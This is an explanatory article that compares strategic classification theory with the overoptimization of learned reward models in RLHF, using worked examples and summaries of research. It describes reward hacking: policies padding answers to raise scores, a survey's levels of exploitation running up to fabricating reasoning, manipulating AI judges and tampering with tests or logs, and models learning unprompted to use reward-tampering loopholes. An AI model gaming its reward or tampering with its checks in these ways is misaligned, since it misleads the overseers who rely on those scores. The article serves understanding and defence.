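# What strategic classification theory says about policies that exploit learned reward models

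## What are strategic classification and learned reward models, and why compare them?

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that studies how to learn classifiers that still work when people adapt to them. A classifier is a rule, learned from past examples, that sorts cases into groups such as "admit" and "reject". Ordinary learning theory assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. That assumption fails when the people being classified know something about the rule, want a particular decision, and can change their recorded features by spending money or effort.

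A learned reward model scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a language model, a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, including some that score well without being good. This resembles strategic classification, but it is less clear how much of the theory carries over.

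### The attic full of unread books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office with records of past pupils could predict success fairly well by counting books. But books are cheap, and once parents learn that the number matters, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This raises the count without improving the child's prospects, and if enough parents do this, the count stops predicting anything.

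No parent in this story has lied or broken a rule. Hardt and colleagues call this behaviour gaming, by which they mean using permitted means to gain an advantage that the rule's designer did not intend. Below, gaming has a slightly narrower meaning, a change that raises the score without raising true quality. True quality is whatever the designer wants, which here is success at school. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives a more familiar example, loan applicants who open or close credit cards and bank accounts to raise their credit scores.

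Gaming a classifier can require money or conflict with a person's own goals, which limits how much people do it. Parents who buy books to influence a classifier's prediction about their child have to pay for them. A spammer can reword a message to get past a filter, but removing the malware link would defeat the purpose of sending it.

The order of moves matters too. The admissions office first publishes a rule and sticks to it, and the parents then act knowing the rule. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The party that commits first is the leader, and the party that reacts is the follower. The follower's best response is the action that serves it best, given the rule and the cost of changing.

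Suppose the office admits children from homes with at least 100 books. A family with 120 already qualifies, so it does nothing. A family with 50 buys 50 more if a place is worth more to it than the books cost, but has no reason to buy more than that. A family with no books would have to pay twice as much and may decide not to buy any. The office's advantage as leader is that it can predict these choices before it publishes its rule, if it knows the price of books and what a place is worth to parents.

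The office and the parents are not enemies, either. Hardt and colleagues decline to model the situation as a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because when a good student gets into a good college both sides are pleased. The office wants to admit the right children, judged by what they were like before anyone went shopping. (The formal game, with its payoffs and proofs, needs separate treatment.)

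### From human preferences to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model against a learned reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base policy is the same model before reinforcement learning begins.

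Each preference is a choice between two outputs. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early and influential application at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries, and released nearly 65,000 of these comparisons. The choices are noisy; on a sample of them, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

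A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, *r*, for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

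If responses A and B have equal scores, A has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chances, and a score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. A probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31, and 27% gives 1.31. The calculation uses only which answer the rater chose, not the reason, so any feature that helps predict the choices lowers the penalty, whether it is accuracy, tidy formatting or a confident tone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that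 many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, that more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity, and that a feature which merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

The policy then generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats many times. In the basic version, no person rates the new responses, and the reward model's scores are used in place of human ratings throughout.

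Developers rarely let the score drive training alone. They subtract a charge for moving away from the base policy, so that training maximizes

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base policy})$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses from the current policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is now than under the base policy. A response that has become ten times as probable counts as 2.3 in the average, and one that has become a thousand times as probable counts as 6.9. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy concentrates on responses that the base policy would almost never have given. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the base policy,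 even when moving further away would raise its score.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's responses, which might otherwise collapse into a single pattern. It also keeps the responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because its scores are largely unreliable outside that range. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026.

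RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and these need no learned model of human preference. Reward models remain important for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or whether a summary misses the main point.

### Goodhart's law and the padded answer

Writers on both problems appeal to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original wording, which Lambert quotes, is more exact about what fails. In that version, an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For example, books and school success were correlated when nobody bought books to get into school, and that correlation may collapse once people do.

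Hardt and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to classifiers, and a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, applies it to reward models. According to the survey, high scores go along with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data. The score for those outputs depends mostly on superficial traits.

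The result is overoptimization, which means continuing to train after true quality has started to fall, while the reward model's score still rises. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizing policies, optimizing some more heavily than others against an early version of their reward model, and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning a high score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of the goal.

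Padding is a common example. Raters comparing two answers have often preferred the longer one, perhaps because it looked more thorough. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always choosing the longer answer would have matched the raters 55.7% of the time in a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, which is not much better than chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes a consistent but modest length effect in human preference data.

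The reward model amplified a modest preference for longer answers. Among answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. During reinforcement learning, the policy's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only about 2% of the gain in score remained. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues more generally that standard RLHF pipelines can turn slight quirks in preference data into badly skewed scores.

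Not all of that extra length was padding. A longer answer may contain more information, and AI judges standing in for human raters chose the trained policy's answers over the original ones 58% of the time, though such judges may be biased towards longer answers. The experiment therefore shows where the score came from, but not that the answers got worse.

Not all reward models still err in this direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on correct answers to school mathematics problems, each in a concise version and a padded one nearly three times as long. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, scored long answers so much lower that a concise wrong answer could beat a wordy correct one.

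### Why compare the two problems?

In both problems, someone learns a rule from past data, and something then responds to that rule. The rule relies partly on correlations that held while nobody was acting on them. Book counts and answer lengths play similar roles, since each was decent evidence of quality until it was rewarded.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in nearly these terms, as the search for a reward model that is robust to the policy that will be trained on it. It treats the policy as the adversary that finds the largest exploit. In this framing, the designer of the reward model is like the admissions office. The comparison is imperfect because parents have their own aims and decide what to do, whereas a policy is a distribution that an algorithm adjusts. Whether the policy amounts to a follower playing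 a best response has to be argued term by term. The developer also influences the policy's costs by choosing β, while an admissions office doesn't set the price of books.

If the comparison holds well enough, strategic classification suggests that people who train reward models should anticipate how the policy will respond, reward what causes quality, and expect the data to shift.

In the standard formulation, which *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) sets out, the decision-maker anticipates people's responses by choosing the classifier that will predict best after everyone has made their changes. The admissions office would judge a rule by the children it lets in after families have bought books in response. The designer of a reward model would judge the model more by the policy it produces than by how well it predicts a stored set of human choices.

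The advice to reward what causes quality responds to a gap in the early theory, which treated every response as manipulation that changes a person's features but not the person. This is often too pessimistic, because an action that changes a feature can also change the outcome the feature was meant to predict, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) observes. If reading with a child helps at school, a rule that rewards it will also encourage parents to do it, which the office should welcome. Features are causal if changing them changes true quality, and spurious if they only correlate with it. If a reward model scored answers on causal features alone, the policy could raise its score only by writing better answers. But preference pairs record which answer people chose, so the causes have to be inferred.

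Using a rule changes the world it describes, so the data shift. Researchers call learning under this condition performative prediction, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes as a setting in which repeated deployment alters the data. After the admissions office has counted books for one season, its files record many attics full of books. If it learns a new rule from those files, next year's parents will respond to the new rule. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar gap in RLHF, where developers check a reward model on one collection of responses while training pushes the policy towards another, so a flaw can go undetected and still shape the policy. One remedy is to keep collecting data. Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure so that it could be repeated, with each round having people compare summaries from the latest policy, fitting a new reward model to all the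 comparisons so far, and training against that model.

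## How does strategic classification model gaming, and what does it prove?

Hardt and colleagues turn the admissions story into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the admissions office. Contestant acts for the applicants, each of whom has features *x*, such as a number of books. A function *h* gives the correct decision for each applicant, +1 for accept and −1 for reject. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which also outputs +1 or −1. Contestant then changes each applicant's features from *x* to Δ(*x*), at a cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)) that both players know. The payoffs are

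$$\text{Jury: } \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))]$$

Jury's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. (In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study the case where changing the features also changes the correct decision.)

Contestant's payoff is the average decision minus the average cost. The best response chooses, for each applicant, the features *y* with the largest difference between the two:

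$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,[f(y) - c(x,y)]$$

An applicant whom *f* already accepts has no reason to move. A rejected applicant gets −1 by staying at *x* and 1 − *c*(*x*, *y*) by moving to accepted features *y*, so moving is better only if the cost is below 2. That threshold is the gap between the payoffs for rejection (−1) and acceptance (+1), so a cost of 1 is half of what acceptance is worth. Applicants who move choose the accepted features with the lowest cost, and Hardt and colleagues assume that anyone facing a cost of exactly 2 does not move.

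The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach once Contestant has responded is the strategic maximum:

$$\text{OPT} = \max_f \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$$

Their theorems measure learning algorithms against this benchmark, which can be well below 100%.

### Raising the cutoff

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those above 50 are qualified. Each added point lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.1 and getting in raises it by 2, so applicants will add anything less than 20 points to get in.

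If Jury sets the cutoff at 50, everyone above 30 gets in. The applicants between 30 and 50 are unqualified and make up a fifth of the total, so accuracy is 80%. Jury does better with a cutoff of 70. An applicant with a score of 51 will spend 1.9 to reach it, while one with a score of 49 would have to spend 2.1 and does not try. Everyone above 50 and nobody else gets in, so accuracy is 100%.

The higher cutoff doesn't reduce spending, however. With a cutoff of 50, unqualified applicants between 30 and 50 spend an average of 1.0 each. With a cutoff of 70, qualified applicants between 50 and 70 spend the same average amount to get a decision they deserved anyway.

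Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) study this side effect in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define a classifier's social burden as the minimum cost of being accepted, averaged over all qualified people. They set the value of acceptance to 1, but the figures below still use 2.

| Cutoff | Who gets in | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 30 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 | above 40 | 90% | 0.1 |
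| 70 | above 50 | 100% | 0.4 |
| 80 | above 60 | 90% | 0.9 |

At a cutoff of 70, the burden is 0.4 rather than 1.0 because three in five qualified applicants are already above 70 and incur no cost. At 80, the burden includes the cost of reaching the cutoff for applicants between 50 and 60, even though they give up because that cost is too high.

Milli and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds more widely. They assume that moving to features with a higher chance of being qualified always takes effort, that it takes more effort the further one goes, and that moving the other way takes none. (The example is cruder, since the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 50.) Every classifier then has the same effect as some cutoff on that chance. A decision-maker who ignored gaming would set the cutoff at 50%. Raising it improves accuracy up to a point and then reduces it, but never reduces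 the burden on qualified people. Any classifier that is more accurate under gaming than the 50% cutoff therefore places a greater burden on them.

They recommend considering cutoffs between the naive one and the most accurate one. In the table, a cutoff of 60 recovers half the lost accuracy with a quarter of the burden.

The burden is also uneven if changing features costs some people more than others. Suppose each point costs half the applicants 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they have less free time, and Jury cannot tell who they are. These applicants will add fewer than 10 points. The highest possible accuracy is now 95%, and every cutoff from 60 to 70 reaches it, so a Jury that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs to another. But a cutoff of 60 wrongly accepts some unqualified applicants with the lower cost, while a cutoff of 70 wrongly rejects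 some qualified applicants with the higher cost and makes the average burden four times as high.

Milli and colleagues illustrate the unevenness with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cutoff therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, even if each point costs everyone the same. The researchers calculated this from real scores and an assumed cost per point. They did not measure what borrowers spent.

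### What Jury can learn from examples

So far Jury has known the correct decision for everyone. In practice it has only a sample of past cases, and whether it can learn a good classifier from them depends on the form of the cost. The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues covers costs that they call separable:

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

The cost has one term that depends only on the destination and another that depends only on the starting point. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 100 books minus the price of the 50 the family already owns.

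With a separable cost, the accepted features with the lowest cost are the same for everyone, regardless of starting point. The classifier affects who gets accepted only through the cost of those features, so Jury can also accept all features that cost at least as much without losing accuracy. Jury then only has to choose the cutoff. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm finds who in the sample could reach it at a cost below 2 and counts the wrong decisions. It then picks the cutoff with the fewest.

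Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this algorithm very probably comes within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum, and that it runs efficiently. This holds for any pattern of correct decisions, even one that no efficient algorithm could learn from ordinary data, because gaming hides differences between applicants. If two applicants would both gain by changing to the same accepted features, Jury can't separate them, even if it knows exactly how they differ.

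The guarantee is relative to the strategic maximum, so it is weak when gaming costs little. If points cost 0.02 each in the earlier example, practically everyone would raise their score to 100 if acceptance required it. Jury could then only accept everyone or reject everyone, and an algorithm with 50% accuracy would satisfy the theorem. The theorem's formula also requires about 400,000 examples for a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, although worst-case bounds like this usually overstate the number needed.

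Other costs are harder to handle. Suppose the cost is the distance between two places on a map, so that the easiest destination to reach depends on where an applicant starts. Accepting a place lets in everyone near it, qualified or not, and Jury has to find the best combination of places to accept. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard for costs of this kind, which means that no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains NP-hard even if Jury knows the correct decision for every applicant. The proof turns logic puzzles into maps where neighbouring points are 1.5 apart and all others are 2.5 apart. Applicants will move 1.5 to be accepted, but not 2.5.

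Any cost on a finite population is the minimum of some number of separable costs. A second algorithm uses this fact, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. The hardness result concerns the worst case and approximation to within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out rougher approximations or methods that do well on the problems that arise in practice.

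### Training through the response

The usual way to learn a classifier is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. In the score example, this selects a cutoff of 50, which makes no errors on records from before anyone gamed but gets a fifth of the decisions wrong in use. A cutoff of 70 would make no errors in use, but the method does not select it because it misclassifies a fifth of the old records. Collecting more of the same records would only increase confidence in the cutoff of 50.

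*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a decision based on three behaviours, of which the most informative is also the easiest to change. Ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data, but 4,198 once the simulated people changed their behaviour in response. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 in use. The researchers chose the settings to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the gap is not typical.

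In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) credit Zhang and Conitzer (2021), among others, with extending the theory of learning from examples to strategic classification. Their own contribution is a practical training method, strategic empirical risk minimization, which chooses the classifier that makes the total penalty for errors after the response as small as possible:

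$$\min_f \sum_i L(\Delta_f(x_i),\, y_i,\, f)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct label for example *i*, and *L* is the penalty for a wrong decision. The classifier *f* affects this sum twice, first by determining where each person moves and then by classifying them there. With a cutoff of 70, the calculation moves an applicant from 51 to 70 before checking the decision, so it counts the decision as correct.

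A computer can try every value of a single cutoff, but a classifier with many adjustable numbers needs gradient descent, which changes all of them in small steps that reduce the total penalty. This is difficult because an applicant's best response jumps. With a cutoff of 50, an applicant at 29 doesn't move, while one at 31 moves 19 points. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sharp line between reject and accept with a smooth curve, and compute each person's response with an optimization routine whose output changes smoothly as the classifier changes. The gradient then reflects how people would move if the classifier changed slightly.

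The same method can account for social burden by adding it to the quantity that training minimizes. On data about credit card defaults, a small weight on the burden reduced it with little or no loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem of Milli and colleagues, which implies that greater accuracy brings a greater burden but does not specify how much greater. When points were harder to gain for one group of applicants than for another, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 60 cut the burden by three quarters without reducing accuracy.

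### A test on spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They kept the 15 of 60 recorded features that best identified spam and used their judgement to set a cost for changing each one. Deleting links or phone numbers and gaining followers each cost 1 per standard deviation, while adding words cost 0.1.

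The researchers calculated spammers' best responses to the classifier instead of observing real spammers. They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two groups with a straight boundary. To make the test harder, they gave their algorithm slightly wrong costs. They also added a term to the true cost that grew with the square of the distance moved, and left it out of the costs they gave the algorithm. Their algorithm still beat the SVM, even with only a small amount of gaming.

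When Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment, a standard classifier was right 81% of the time without gaming and about 54% with it, when guessing would give 50%. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% at best, and its accuracy fell quickly to 50% as the squared term in the cost grew. Strategic empirical risk minimization reached about 80% once that term made up at least a fifth of the cost.

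This comparison favours the newer method, because Levanon and Rosenfeld trained it on the same cost function they used to simulate the spammers. It shows how much accuracy a designer can recover by predicting the spammers' response correctly, but is weaker evidence of what happens when the designer misjudges the cost function.

The linear cost also adds up all the changes before setting negative totals to zero, so a spammer can cancel the cost of deleting links by losing followers. Spammers can get past a classifier at zero cost by combining changes in this way, unless it weights the features in exactly the same proportions as the cost does. The squared term gives these combinations a positive cost.

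### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of this approach with real people responding to real incentives. The test imitates phone-based lending, in which an app decides how much to lend based on how an applicant uses their phone. Borrowers try to game such apps. The researchers cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

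The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction of a characteristic such as income or intelligence. The payment rose with the predicted value instead of depending on a single cutoff, which made it more like the output of a reward model.

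With payments of this kind, everyone has some reason to change their behaviour. Suppose the rule pays β for each extra text, and that going from a natural level of *x* texts to *x*\* costs ½*k*(*x*\* − *x*)², where *k* measures how hard it is to change the number of texts. A person will keep adding texts until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at

$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{k}$$

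If *k* were the same for everyone, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. Prediction suffers when some people find gaming easier than others, because a high score may then reflect skill at gaming. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th did.

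To measure these costs, the researchers first recorded behaviour without incentives and then offered randomly chosen payments for single behaviours, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. Each cent offered per text produced about 25 extra texts a week. Calls were harder to change, as the cost estimates imply about two extra calls a week for each cent offered per call.

They used these estimates to train "strategy-robust" rules, designed to account for the response, and compared them with rules from LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear formula and drops the weaker predictors. In the appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the LASSO rule for income deducted about 0.50 shillings for each text sent and added 0.66 for each call made. The strategy-robust rule deducted only 0.10 per text and added 0.53 per call. It gave much less weight to texts, which were easy to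 change, and only slightly less to calls.

In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied which kind of rule each person faced and whether the app disclosed it. Those who saw the rule got the formula in everyday language and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn by behaving differently.

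Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3%, so the robust rules avoided 59% of the loss. The 59% estimate has a standard error of 18.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss.

Despite this success, the cost model appears to have missed some of the ways people responded to disclosure. It predicted that disclosure would raise the robust rule's typical error for income only from $3.58 to $3.59, while the measured loss was 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the measured loss is an average over several characteristics.

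The rules for income were also weak predictors. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income before anyone had a reason to game the rules. A rule that ignored phone use and paid everyone the same amount would have had an error only about 1% larger.

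## Does a policy trained by reinforcement learning behave like a strategic agent?

People in the Kenyan experiment read a rule and changed how they used their phones to suit it. Strategic classification applies to a policy only if the distribution that training produces looks like one that an agent with a payoff and a cost would choose.

### Matching the terms

The parts of the two problems line up as follows.

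| Strategic classification | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| Classifier, which accepts or rejects | Reward model, which gives a score |
| Original features | Base policy's responses to a prompt |
| Changed features | Trained policy's responses |
| Value of being accepted | Score |
| Cost of changing features | β × KL divergence from the base policy |
| Correct decision | True quality |
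| Accuracy after people respond | Average true quality after training |

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to set up a Stackelberg game. The provider of the reward model is the leader, and the language model is the follower, whose payoff is the score minus the KL penalty.

In the table, an applicant's cost depends on both their original and new features, but the KL penalty compares two whole distributions and does not depend on which old response became which new one. The policy is therefore more like Contestant, the single player who acts for all the applicants in Hardt and colleagues' game, than like any one applicant. The correct decision in that game also stays fixed when features change, whereas a policy that changes its response may change the response's quality.

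### The policy's best response

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability of response *y* under the base policy, and π(*y*) its probability under the policy in training. Training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The bracket contains the response's score minus a charge for how much more probable it has become. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by a factor that grows with the score, then dividing by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

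$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the policy's only best response.

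Comparing two responses gets rid of *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

When β is 1, the last factor equals the odds, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a rater prefers A to B. If the reward model predicts that raters will choose A three times as often as B, the best response triples the odds of A over B. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factor, so the odds rise ninefold. At a β of 0.25 they rise 81-fold, so a fairly mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the policy.

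This formula can also be read as describing a crowd of strategic agents. A policy that always gave response *y* would incur a penalty of −β ln π₀(*y*), which is small for common responses and large for rare ones. Each agent picks the response with the highest score minus this penalty, but misjudges every response by a random amount. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale β, the share of agents choosing each response equals its probability under π\*. Economists use the same calculation, called a logit model, to predict how consumers divide between products.

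### Three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The first is wrong, with a true quality of 0 and a reward model score of 0. The second is correct, with a quality of 1 and a score of 1. The third is padded nonsense, with a quality of 0 but a score of 3. The base policy gives the wrong answer with probability 0.5, the correct one with probability 0.499 and the nonsense with probability 0.001.

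The table shows the best response as the penalty weakens. The first column is 1/β, so the penalty in the top row is large enough to keep the policy from moving.

| 1/β | Wrong | Correct | Padded nonsense | Average score | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 2.6 |
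| 4 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 2.71 | 5.6 |

Only the correct answer has any quality, so the average true quality equals the probability of that answer. It rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then drops to 0.14, while the average score rises throughout. This is overoptimization, and it happens here even though the training works perfectly.

Under the formula, a small increase in 1/β makes responses that score above the current average more probable and those below it less probable. The correct answer scores 1, so its probability rises until the average score reaches 1. This turning point comes when 1/β is about 1.84 and the correct answer has a probability of 81%. Beyond it, the nonsense keeps the average above 1, so the correct and wrong answers both become less probable.

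Strategic classification's comparison of gain and cost also applies here. Always giving the correct answer would incur a penalty of about 0.7β, and always giving the nonsense would incur 6.9β. The nonsense earns two more points, which exceeds the extra penalty of 6.2β only if β is below about 0.32. When β equals that threshold, the policy gives the two responses equally often.

A check on the base policy's own responses would probably miss the flaw. The reward model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, and only about one pair of responses in 500 would include the nonsense.

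### The measured curves

Real policies choose among far more than three responses, but the quality of their responses can rise and fall in the same way. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). The paper used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, because human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to most of them. They then optimized policies against a smaller model while tracking the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

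They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the change in gold score closely followed

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, *b* sets how fast the gains erode, and each method has its own values for both. By these formulas, best-of-*n* loses everything it gained at twice the distance where its quality peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

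Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, optimizing the score always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain the fall in quality, so the errors must have some other pattern. In the three-response example, the one large error is on a response that the base policy almost never gives.

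Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The size of the policy mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between predicted and actual quality was almost the same. One might have expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model more, since a cleverer applicant should find more ways to game a rule.

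The KL penalty also did less than the theory implies. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty. In theory, a policy's best response with no penalty is to always give the highest-scoring answer. The trained policies instead moved away from the base policy gradually, and the researchers could stop them at any point. Adding a penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at a given distance from the base policy. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

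This complicates the match between the KL penalty and the cost of changing features, because the length of training and the algorithm also limit how far a policy moves. Proximal policy optimization, which Gao and colleagues used, restrains how far each update can take the policy from a recent version of itself. A designer who plugs β into the best-response formula predicts where the policy would end up if training ran to completion, which may be well beyond where it is when training stops.

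Later work gives more reason to expect that more capable policies will exploit their graders more. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe four levels of exploitation: exploiting surface features such as length, fabricating reasoning, manipulating an AI judge, and tampering with the tests or logs that determine the reward. They expect policies to move up these levels as they become more capable. The comparison of two policy sizes in the GPT-3 experiments is weak evidence against this, because those policies could only answer prompts. An agent with access to files and tools has many more ways to raise its score. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, including one that allowed tampering with the reward. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

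### Finding the response without knowing the rule

The applicants in the basic theory know the classifier exactly, but a policy in training has no such access to the reward model. The algorithm samples responses from the policy, obtains their scores, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the high-scoring responses more likely. A response's score can therefore influence training directly only if the policy produces that response.

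In the three-response example, a batch of 100 samples from the base policy has about a 10% chance of containing the padded nonsense, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The reward model's mistake has no effect until that response is sampled. Training then makes the response more probable, so it appears more often and training reinforces it again. In a real policy, similar responses share parameters, so rewarding an answer that is slightly longer than usual makes longer answers more likely in general. Training can therefore reach a heavily padded style by small steps without having sampled it at the start.

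Real applicants do not respond perfectly either, and *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that the theory should not assume they do. Applicants who responded perfectly would either move exactly to the cutoff or stay where they are, so a cutoff of 50 in the earlier example would leave no scores between 30 and 50 and a spike at 50.

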